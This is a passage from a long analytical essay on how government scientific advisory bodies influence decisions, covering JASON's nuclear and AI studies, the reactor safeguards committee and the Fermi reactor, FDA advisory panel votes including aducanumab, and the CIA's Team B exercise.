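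That report was *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior official suggest in the spring of 1966 that American forces could "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson, Weinberg and two colleagues were appalled, and decided to study what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons in this way. They finished in March 1967.

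In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues assessed the military consequences of using such weapons by looking at possible targets, troop movements and enemy responses. They concluded that no military advantage would outweigh the political damage. American troops were packed into a few exposed bases and would suffer badly if the other side replied with nuclear weapons. They also expected insurgents elsewhere to try to acquire such weapons, as Kucia reported in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* when the study became public in 2003. The Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* includes a warning that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations and a judgement that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

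The evidence that JASON's advice prevented the use of nuclear weapons is thin, although JASON physicists made that claim to their critics in the 1970s. Dyson recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the remark had come from Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who advised Johnson, and said he did not know whether Taylor was serious. Dyson had hoped that the report would help anyone in the Pentagon who was arguing against the idea. Levi, in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, says that the government shelved the option after the study, but that nobody knows how seriously officials had considered it. The surviving accounts also rely heavily on memory. Seymour Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, warned readers that recollections fade and run together after nearly 40 years.

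So the study passes only one step of the test of influence, because its advice is clear but its effect on any decision is not. Someone may have dropped a dangerous plan after reading the report, or there may have been no such plan. Secrecy hurt the authors either way. The list of JASON titles was not classified, so colleagues in Europe could learn that Dyson had written about using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia but could not read that he opposed it.

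The report was more clearly useful much later. The Pentagon released it 19 years after the Nautilus Institute, a research group in California, asked for it. Within days, a senator cited it in the Congressional Record (2003) to argue against any first use of nuclear weapons. The Bush administration was seeking new types of nuclear weapons at the time.

### Nuclear tests and ageing plutonium

JASON's work on the nuclear stockpile is less notorious and easier to connect to government decisions. The 1963 treaty had left underground testing legal. By 1995 President Clinton wanted to ban all tests, but his officials disagreed about whether a new treaty should allow very small ones. The Defense Department wanted to permit explosions of up to 500 tons, about a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

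The Energy Department, which builds and maintains American warheads, asked JASON what the country would lose without such tests. The 14 authors, who included veteran bomb designers from the weapons laboratories, reviewed each type of weapon that the United States meant to keep.

*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) found that the government could have high confidence in all of the weapons. This judgement rested on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapons in the previous 20 years. The paper recommended a steady programme of inspection, research and repair to maintain that confidence. It also recommended increasing each weapon's performance margin, which is the gap between the lowest yield a bomb's first stage is expected to produce and the lowest yield it needs.

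They then worked through the proposed sizes of test:

- Tests of up to 500 tons could show whether the first stage of a bomb had begun to work properly. But to guard against ageing, the government would have to go on testing remanufactured weapons indefinitely, which would turn the ban into a treaty that merely limited the size of tests.
- Tests of up to 100 tons would give only partial and possibly misleading evidence.
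- For "hydronuclear" tests, which release less energy than four pounds of TNT, engineers would have to alter the bomb so drastically that the results would reveal little about small changes in the original.
- If a really serious fault appeared, the useful tests would be larger than 10,000 tons. The United States could then withdraw from the treaty under a standard clause that protects a country's supreme national interests.

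The authors concluded that a permanent ban was consistent with these findings. Their argument was awkward for supporters of the 500-ton limit because it implied that the tests would be most useful only if they never stopped.

The summary, dated August 3, became public unusually fast. On August 4, a senator read an excerpt out of context during a debate on whether to spend $50 million on hydronuclear tests. The Energy Department then gave the full summary to another senator. On August 11, Clinton announced that the United States would insist on a ban on every nuclear test explosion, however small.

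Clinton already wanted a test ban before JASON reported, but the study probably helped him choose the strictest version, since JASON had answered the technical argument for small tests a week before he rejected them. He also faced pressure from the many countries without nuclear weapons that wanted a complete ban. An exception for tiny explosions would have been hard to defend to them.

Opponents of the ban also used the study. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* cited JASON for the point that monitoring very small tests would require cooperation on site. JASON had noted this but said it had not studied the question in detail. The study helped to settle the American negotiating position, but Defense One's article goes too far in crediting it with helping the treaty to "become reality". The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in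 1999 and it has never come into force.

In 2006 JASON reviewed the related question of how long a warhead's plutonium core, or "pit", lasts. As plutonium decays, it damages its own structure and fills with helium, and officials had worked with estimates that a pit might last only 45 to 60 years. The weapons laboratories tested old samples and plutonium they had altered to age faster. JASON checked their work and concluded that most types of pit had a credible minimum life of more than 100 years. The laboratories knew how to deal with the problems in the types with shorter lives.

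The difference mattered because the Energy Department wanted to build large numbers of new pits. A pit made in 1980 might have needed replacing from 2025 on the older estimate, but could last until at least 2080 on the new one. The finding weakened the argument that the country urgently needed a new factory and a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. A year later, Congress cut off the Energy Department's money for that warhead.

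JASON deserves only part of the credit. Its main contribution was to confirm a result that was inconvenient for the people who had paid for it. The laboratories had done the experiments, and Congress had already refused to pay for an earlier pit factory. Officials also had other reasons for wanting the new warhead, such as better protection against accidents and theft.

Both supporters and opponents of new pit production can quote JASON. FAS lists pit ageing among the group's studies for 2019. In that review, JASON complained that the government had neglected research on the subject and urged it to restart pit manufacturing as quickly as it could while the research continued.

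### An early study of AI

In 2016, the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON to study artificial intelligence. JASON's report, completed in January 2017, described how quickly deep learning had improved. Deep learning, which today's AI models still use, trains large artificial neural networks on data. The members warned that nobody could fully explain how such a network reached its answers or predict what it would do with every possible input. Engineers therefore could not verify it as they would ordinary software, which was a serious problem for weapons. JASON recommended that the Pentagon fund research on making the systems reliable.

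The JASON scientists were much less worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. They described it as a small field getting more attention than its progress deserved, and advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on it. They also reported that most computer scientists thought talk of AI threatening human existence was uninformed.

This was a reasonable description of research in 2016, but it turned out to be poor guidance for planning because it encouraged officials to treat general-purpose systems as a distant concern shortly before companies began to build them. The warning about verification has held up much better. The members understood the weaknesses of the existing technology, but that did not enable them to foresee how fast it would change. A separate report on AI in health care is also public.

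### Losing the contract

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, once oversaw JASON for the Pentagon. In 2002 it tried to decide who should join. The members refused, and DARPA ended its support. The Pentagon's research and engineering leadership took over as sponsor, and JASON kept electing its own members. MITRE managed JASON both before and after the dispute, but answered to a different office afterward. Its name is on the cover of the 1995 testing study, although Physics World dates its management from the dispute.

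JASON protected its independence by refusing DARPA's choices of members, but it would have closed if another part of the Pentagon had not wanted it. Accepting DARPA's choices might have done little harm at first, but it would have given every later sponsor a precedent for asking the same.

On March 28, 2019, three days before JASON's framework contract expired, the Pentagon told MITRE that Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, would not renew it. His office, which had earlier rescued JASON, offered to pay for a single study instead. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON could not operate on that basis, because it was set up to do 10 to 15 studies a year.

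A Pentagon spokeswoman told Defense News that the department's needs had changed and that the decision made "the most economic sense". But JASON cost less than $7 million a year, some of it paid by other agencies, while the Pentagon was asking for $104 billion for research and engineering. Steven Aftergood, an analyst at FAS, told Physics World that JASON's disagreements with government policy might have played a role. This was speculation, and nobody has produced a document to support it.

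A former intelligence official doubted that the loss would matter, telling Defense News that they had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, thought that cutting off such expertise was a problem, but she also wanted to know who had ordered the studies and whether policymakers had found them usable. These are fair questions, but they are difficult to answer because most of the reports are secret.

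JASON survived because another customer urgently needed it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after warheads, was planning three studies, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*. The agency's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, learned more about the cancellation after Congressman Jim Cooper asked her about it at a hearing on April 9. On April 25 the agency offered an eight-month contract, from June to the end of January 2020. Defense Daily's *NNSA to Contract for More JASON Work by April* reported that it later kept JASON on for another year.

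Members of both parties in Congress also protested, writing in a May 3 letter that cancelling the contract could damage national security by depriving agencies of "sober and sound advice". *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) published part of the letter. That December Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON similar to the old one. The Pentagon then asked for no money for the group, so the House added $3 million for its overheads.

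In 2021 a different Pentagon office, responsible for buying and maintaining equipment, awarded MITRE a new framework contract worth up to $47 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. HigherGov also shows that by March 2026 the research and engineering office was paying again, through a one-year order worth up to $7 million for MITRE to support JASON until February 28, 2027.

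The framework contract was due to expire on August 27, 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage the group next. It limited the search to government-funded and university-affiliated research centres because it wanted unbiased research, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). The notice, also on HigherGov, describes JASON as an independent group of about 70 scholars.

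Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed every member of the Pentagon's advisory boards in April 2025, but JASON survived. He could not remove its members in the same way because neither he nor his predecessors had appointed them, though he could have cut off their support, as Griffin had in 2019.

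## Advice given in public: reactor safety letters and votes on new drugs

JASON's customers own its reports and keep most of them private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone followed the advice. Two kinds of civilian panel have had to work in public. Since 1957 the law has required the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts on nuclear reactors, to publish its reports. The drug panels of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) debate and vote in public meetings. None of these panels can make binding decisions, so their records are useful for studying what publicity adds to advice.

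### The Fermi reactor letter

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission for a permit to build a power reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. They planned to name it after Enrico Fermi. It would be a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, and would be cooled by liquid sodium. The commission had to judge whether such plants were safe while also encouraging companies to build them.

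Experience with fast breeders was scarce and not encouraging. The commission's small experimental breeder, EBR-I, had partly melted in November 1955. Under some conditions its chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter, whereas in a stable reactor heat slows the reaction.

The part-time safeguards committee reviewed the plan in June. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, traces what happened to its advice. On June 6 the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the commission's general manager that the members knew of no facts or calculations showing the reactor to be unsafe at that site. But he added that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run it there without endangering the public. The committee wanted experiments on the heating problem and on whether the containment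 building would hold if the core melted. It also urged the commission to push ahead with a larger experimental breeder, which could serve as a prototype.

The members all agreed to this, though they differed over how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, one of the optimists, was about 95 per cent confident that they would, and he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 per cent. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and let the commission decide how much risk to accept.

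The commission treated the letter as an internal paper, and its conclusions came out more or less by accident. On June 28 Lewis Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, told a House subcommittee that he intended to go to the groundbreaking on August 8, although the commission had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for research money. Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about the letter.

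Anderson demanded the letter of safety advice. The commission sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, also asked for a copy. The commission refused, although its head of licensing had already given one to the applicant company in mid-June.

On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with Murray against. Their staff agreed with the committee on the known problems but were more hopeful of solving them. In July the company had amended its application to promise many of the experiments the committee wanted. The commissioners stressed that the permit was "conditional", meaning the company could not run the plant until it had shown it to be safe. They declined to mention the split vote in the press release.

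By the four-step test of influence, the letter did not stop the permit but probably changed what the company had to do after getting it. McCullough told his colleagues that he did not think the commission had gone against their advice. But calling the permit conditional added little, because the commission's rules already made every such permit conditional. A company that has spent millions on a nearly finished plant is also harder to refuse than one that has only drawings.

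### The law of 1957

Three trade unions with members in the area petitioned for a hearing at the end of August. On October 9 the commission released the letter and admitted to the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality "was a mistake". By then Anderson had ordered a study of how the commission licensed reactors, and one of its questions was whether to publish the advisory committee's reports.

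Most of the commission's leaders opposed it. The head of licensing expected reports to become less candid. Commissioner Willard Libby doubted that the committee could keep good members if the public might learn their individual positions, and Strauss thought that advice inside the executive branch should stay private. The White House later used similar reasoning to withhold the Garwin report on the supersonic airliner. Harold Vance, who had voted for the permit, came to disagree, pointing out that if the commission withheld such reports, people "must rely solely on the AEC" to judge whether reactors were safe.

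Anderson got his proposals passed by attaching them to the Price-Anderson bill, which the commission badly wanted. The bill offered government cover for nuclear accidents that private insurers could not fully insure. A commission study had estimated that the worst accident it considered might kill up to 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a power station in Illinois if the bill failed. The commission reluctantly accepted Anderson's amendments, and Eisenhower signed the bill on September 2, 1957.

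The new law made the safeguards committee a permanent statutory body and required it to review every application for a power or test reactor. The commission had to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each application. Representative Chet Holifield also wanted to forbid the commission to license a reactor after an adverse report, which he said would give the committee "some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected the idea, leaving the committee's advice public but not binding.

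The letters began almost at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public index, *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports*, lists five from the last four months of 1957. One, ACRS's *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), cites the amended law in its opening sentence and reviews a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio.

### The 1966 accident and later safety rules

The unions won their challenge to the Fermi permit in a federal appeals court in 1960. The company and the government appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1962, ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) reviewed an application to run the plant at very low power, up to one megawatt of heat.

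On October 5, 1966, a metal plate came loose inside the reactor vessel at Enrico Fermi 1 and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Two fuel assemblies partly melted before the operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped. Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) visited the site in November 1969 to look at the preparations for a restart. The full committee reported on them the next month in a public letter, ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed permanently two years later.

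The accident did not prove the committee right about the heating problem that had most worried it in 1956, because that problem was not the cause. Brooks came closest to predicting what happened when he wrote that summer that new reactors always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can seriously affect safety. He gave this as his reason for wanting a prototype first. The commission could reply that the plant had failed without harming the public, but one small meltdown is weak evidence of whether the building would have contained a large one.

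The committee had a clearer effect on the rules for ordinary reactors. In the mid-1960s companies applied to build water-cooled plants much larger than any then running. The members doubted that the containment building would hold if the cooling failed and the core of such a reactor melted. At their urging, the commission set up a task force on core melting in 1966 and, over the following years, required much stronger emergency cooling systems. By then the committee had to write a public letter on every application, so the commission could hardly have granted the permits and kept those doubts private.

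The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" for the committee's legal duties. He also ordered that the committee's licensing reviews focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025).

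Trump could not simply abolish the committee the way Nixon had abolished his own science advisers, because Congress had written it into law. Its legal duties are fairly broad and include reviewing safety studies and licence applications and advising on whether safety standards are adequate, according to *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a summary of the order by the law firm Winston & Strawn. But much depends on who decides what is novel. The Fermi reactor would easily have qualified as novel. The large water-cooled reactors of the 1960s might not have, since engineers already knew the basic design and the trouble came from making it bigger.

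### How often the FDA follows its panels

Votes on drugs are easier to count than letters about reactors. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and for some drugs it first convenes an advisory committee. Most members are outside doctors and scientists, and others represent patients, consumers or the industry. The company and the agency's staff present their analyses, and the members usually vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote.

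In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Zhang and colleagues studied 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which panels voted on drugs and other medical products. The FDA's action differed from the panel's advice 22 per cent of the time, and more often when the panel was divided. Members' conflicts of interest, public speakers and media coverage made no detectable difference to how often the FDA departed from the advice.

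When the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees, it was usually stricter. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports 62 decisions that were stricter than the panel's advice and 21 that were more lenient. The exception was the safety of products already on sale. The FDA departed from 13 of 27 votes on new warnings, restrictions or withdrawals, and in 12 of those cases it did not take the recommended step within a year.

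Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, counted 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with what the FDA did, 262 (88 per cent) matched. The table gives their results for new drugs only. It leaves out tied votes, and the last column also leaves out eight votes that panels replaced by voting again on the same drug.

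| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| FDA action matched the vote | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The 88 per cent match between votes and decisions is weaker evidence of the panels' influence than it seems, because much of it would occur even if the FDA ignored the votes. By November 2022 the agency had approved 162 of the 207 drugs (78 per cent), and the panels had backed 147 (71 per cent). If the votes and decisions were unrelated, about 115 drugs would still have received both a favourable vote and an approval, and about 13 would have received neither. That makes 128 matches out of 207, or 62 per cent, by chance.

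The real figure is well above 62 per cent, so the votes and the decisions are related, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Panel members and FDA staff read the same trial results, and a drug that plainly works will convince both. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the panel persuades the agency, the panel predicts what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency arranges the panel to get the answer it wants. All three would produce the same table, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the agency thought before the meeting, which is the first step of the test of influence.

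*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, goes further and interprets the same figures as a sign that the FDA uses panels to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. That may be true, but the figures alone can't establish a motive.

Apparent disagreement can also mislead, because at least 12 of the 20 approvals that followed a vote against came more than a year later, when the company may have had new evidence. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. So a vote against a drug was often followed by a delay rather than a final refusal. But the FDA seldom asked for a second opinion on the new data, and only eight drugs went back for another vote. Six of them had lost the first vote, all eight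 won the second, and the FDA approved them all.

Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisers can depend on the cut-off date. Many of the drugs that the agency at first held back against its panels' advice later won approval, including 29 of the 48 new products in the 2019 study, so it can look stricter after one year but more lenient after ten.

### Aducanumab and the problem of famous cases

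The best-known recent dispute concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed to be failing, then reported that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one of them but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its panel whether the trial with the favorable result, taken by itself, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain.

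The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021. It used a faster route called accelerated approval, reasoning that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The panel had not voted on that argument. Three members resigned within days, among them Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who called it probably the worst approval decision in recent American history. (He is also one of the authors of the 2023 count.)

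The panel failed to stop the approval, but it may have pushed the FDA onto a different legal route that required Biogen to run another trial. The vote also gave doctors and insurers a public expert judgement to weigh against the agency's. In 2022 Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, restricted payment for the drug to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen gave the drug up. Medicare reviewed the evidence itself, so the vote was at most part of the reason. But people could act on the panel's doubts while the drug was still on sale, whereas the Garwin report came out only after Congress had cancelled the supersonic airliner.

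The FDA's approval of aducanumab after a negative advisory vote was unusual. Daval said the controversy prompted him and his colleagues to study how often such approvals happened, and he put the rate at "about once a year, from 2010 to 2021," according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports six approvals after negative votes in a separate count of drug and device decisions from 2017 to 2022.

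Brennan notes that these lenient decisions are the rarer kind but get most of the attention. For example, the FDA approved the cancer drug selinexor in 2019 after its panel had voted eight to five to wait for more trial results. In the 2008–2015 data, the agency was usually stricter than its panel when the two disagreed. It held back 48 new products that the panel had favoured and approved eight against the panel's advice.

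The history of scientific advice has the same problem, because quarrels leave behind lawsuits, hearings and angry memoirs, while advice that an official quietly follows or drops leaves few records. The hydrogen bomb, missile defence and the supersonic airliner are famous cases because people fought about them, so they can't show how often governments take advice. Even the Fermi permit was unusual. Mazuzan and Walker point out that the commission had already issued two permits by the same procedure without uproar, both for reactor types that experts understood better.

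Counting decisions is a good way to learn how often advice fails, but it gives every decision the same weight. In the table, aducanumab, a possible treatment for millions of people, counts the same as a drug for a rare disease. A panel whose sponsor follows its advice in 95 cases out of 100 may still be of little use if the other five matter most. Famous cases are good for learning how advice fails.

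### Fewer panels since 2025

A high rate of agreement also doesn't cover decisions on which nobody asked for advice. The FDA had begun consulting its panels less often well before 2025. Daval and colleagues found that the number of panel meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. They also cite an earlier study in which the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a panel fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021.

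The second Trump administration cut panel meetings much further. The agency held 14 across all its products in 2025, down from 38 the year before, and drug meetings fell by 72 per cent (Lawrence 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In April 2025 the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organise them. That September the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs, though he would still consult them on general questions (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). He left the agency that autumn.

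Officials' complaints were partly practical. A senior official told reporters anonymously in March 2026 that the committees were slow and costly and that members "do not do their homework". Preparing for a public meeting can be expensive. Sydnexis, which was developing an eye drug, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for one before the FDA decided not to hold it. The agency then rejected the drug.

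The FDA also seemed to follow its panels less often. It went against three of seven in 2025, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024, according to an investment bank's figures in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that panels had opposed and rejected one that a panel had backed. Seven meetings are too few to prove much, since three or more disagreements would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if the true rate were still 16 per cent.

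The FDA held no panel on a drug application for nine months after July 2025. It resumed on April 30, 2026, with reviews of two cancer drugs. One consultant called this a restart "in a narrow sense" in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). In late July 2026 a panel voted nine to three against a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The next day it voted ten to three for a melanoma treatment that the agency had twice rejected (Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*).

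Another July meeting raised doubts about the advisers. The FDA was considering whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel included people who promoted them (Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Publicity let outsiders see the problem with the panel's membership before the vote but did not fix it.

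On September 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new panel members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its work. Career staff used to handle these appointments, but three agency officials told Lawrence in the spring that the White House now has to approve them.

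## Panels shaped by their membership: Team B and the AI security commission

If the White House can approve or reject each member of a drug panel, it can influence the advice before anyone has looked at the evidence. Two earlier panels with good access and influence also raised the suspicion that the choice of members had shaped the advice. In 1976, the CIA let a group called Team B study its secret evidence on Soviet forces. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, advised the government on AI while several of its members worked for companies that sold it.

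### How the CIA came to appoint Team B

Each year the US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces, a secret forecast that officials used in planning the defence budget. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures, thought these estimates were too reassuring. The three-man committee that reviewed the estimates for the board included Edward Teller and John Foster, who had both defended the Safeguard anti-missile system before Congress.

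In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed to President Ford that a rival group analyse the same evidence. William Colby, the director of Central Intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. Bush and the board had settled the rules by June 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

The CIA set up three "B" teams. Two studied technical questions, Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, which people now call Team B, studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Pipes (1986) recalled in *Team B* that he took two names from a CIA list of mostly officers and defence scientists. He proposed nine more, and the CIA turned down two of them. The ten members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and General Daniel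 Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Two others, Paul Wolfowitz and General Jasper Welch, still worked for the government.

Pipes insisted that the CIA, not the advisory board, had searched for the experts, but the Senate committee found that board members took an active part in the selection. Nobody disputes what kind of experts they wanted, because Team B wrote in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

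Team B had excellent access. Its members received the intelligence that the agencies' analysts were using, though they had to read the most sensitive papers at CIA headquarters. They had at most twelve weeks. (A memorandum, the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), dates their first meeting to August 18. Pipes, writing ten years later, put it a week later, so his memory for details was not perfect.)

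On November 5 Team B met the analysts who wrote the official estimate, and the two sides debated their drafts. The agencies sent junior analysts to face Team B's generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes recalled that one question left the first speaker with his mouth open, unable to reply. The Senate committee criticised the mismatch. Such a debate tests seniority and confidence at least as much as evidence.

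### What Team B concluded

Team B's main charge was "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. Most American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterring an attack. Team B argued that analysts had attributed this view to Moscow in the official estimates. It said they had relied on satellites and electronic surveillance to count weapons and had neglected what Soviet officers wrote about using them.

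Team B judged that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every branch of their forces. It thought the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983. Team B had not compared the two countries' forces, so it did not claim that the Soviet Union was already ahead.

Team B's influence on the official estimate is uncertain. Pipes recalled that the draft he saw in October hardly differed from earlier estimates, but that the version presented on December 2 matched Team B's views on all the essentials. He suspected that Bush had ordered the changes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which examined the documents, rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". Team B itself had acknowledged that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years. Team B probably pushed the analysts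 further in a direction they were already taking.

Its conclusions soon reached the public. The *Boston Globe* described the exercise in October, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page on December 26, weeks before Jimmy Carter took office promising to cut the defence budget. The report itself was still secret ten years later, so readers could learn that a panel of experts had concluded that the Soviet threat was worse than the CIA thought, but could not check how the panel had reached that view.

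### Bombers, submarines and missing evidence

American analysts disagreed about whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was meant for targets in Europe and China or in the United States. Team B noted that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had hardly practised refuelling in the air, and had not moved the bombers to forward bases, all of which suggested the shorter-range role. But it also expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". It reasoned that this many Backfires, together with another new bomber, would be more than the Soviets needed for Europe and China alone.

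The Soviet Union had just over 20 Backfires in service at the time, so the forecast implied building about 65 a year. Anne Cahn, whose 1971 study had compared the advisers on missile defence, later examined Team B's predictions and found that the Soviets had 235 Backfires in 1984, less than half the forecast. Team B had also used the expected number as evidence of what the aircraft was for, so the error affected that judgement too.

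Team B's reasoning about submarines was stranger. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them. Navies normally listen for submarines, but they can also look for other traces, such as magnetic disturbances or a wake. The official estimate was that the Soviets had little chance of finding American submarines in the open ocean in the next ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily on detection methods that did not rely on sound, and found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that they might already have deployed one.

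Finding no sign of a weapon cannot make it more likely that the weapon exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the Soviets have a weapon, and that American intelligence would detect it 60 per cent of the time if they did. In 100 such cases, the weapon would exist in 50, and the search would miss it in 20 of those. The search would also find nothing in the 50 cases with no weapon. So after a search that finds nothing, the chance that the weapon exists is 20 in 70, or about 29 per cent. Even if the Soviets could hide the weapon perfectly, the chance would only stay at 50 per cent.

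Team B did call for a thorough review of the evidence by scientists "of indisputable neutrality", and until then claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. That was a reasonable position, and the suspicion had some basis, since the Soviet navy fitted some of its attack submarines with instruments for detecting wakes. But no evidence has emerged that the navy could track American missile submarines across the open ocean, which was the question the official estimate had answered.

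Team B was also wrong about where Soviet spending was heading. It saw no sign that Soviet leaders were ready to cut the military budget to raise living standards. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown.

### The case for challenging the CIA

Team B's defenders had good reason to want a second opinion. In separate remarks attached to the Senate report, Senator Malcolm Wallop recounted how the estimates had lagged behind events. Analysts first predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles. When the Soviets came close, the analysts thought they were unlikely to exceed the American number by much, and when the Soviets did, the analysts doubted that they wanted decisive superiority. Colby had ordered an internal review of the CIA's record, hoping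 to avoid an outside one. According to the advisory board's executive secretary, the internal review was so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept the Team B experiment.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the one-sided membership. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why the estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that Team B's report has lasting value because some of the faults it identified still affect American assessments.

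Senator Gary Hart replied that the estimates already allowed for dissent. The Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department did, and any department could record its disagreement. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. Almost thirty years later, the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* blamed the hard-liners behind the idea for refusing to accept the balanced judgement of professionals.

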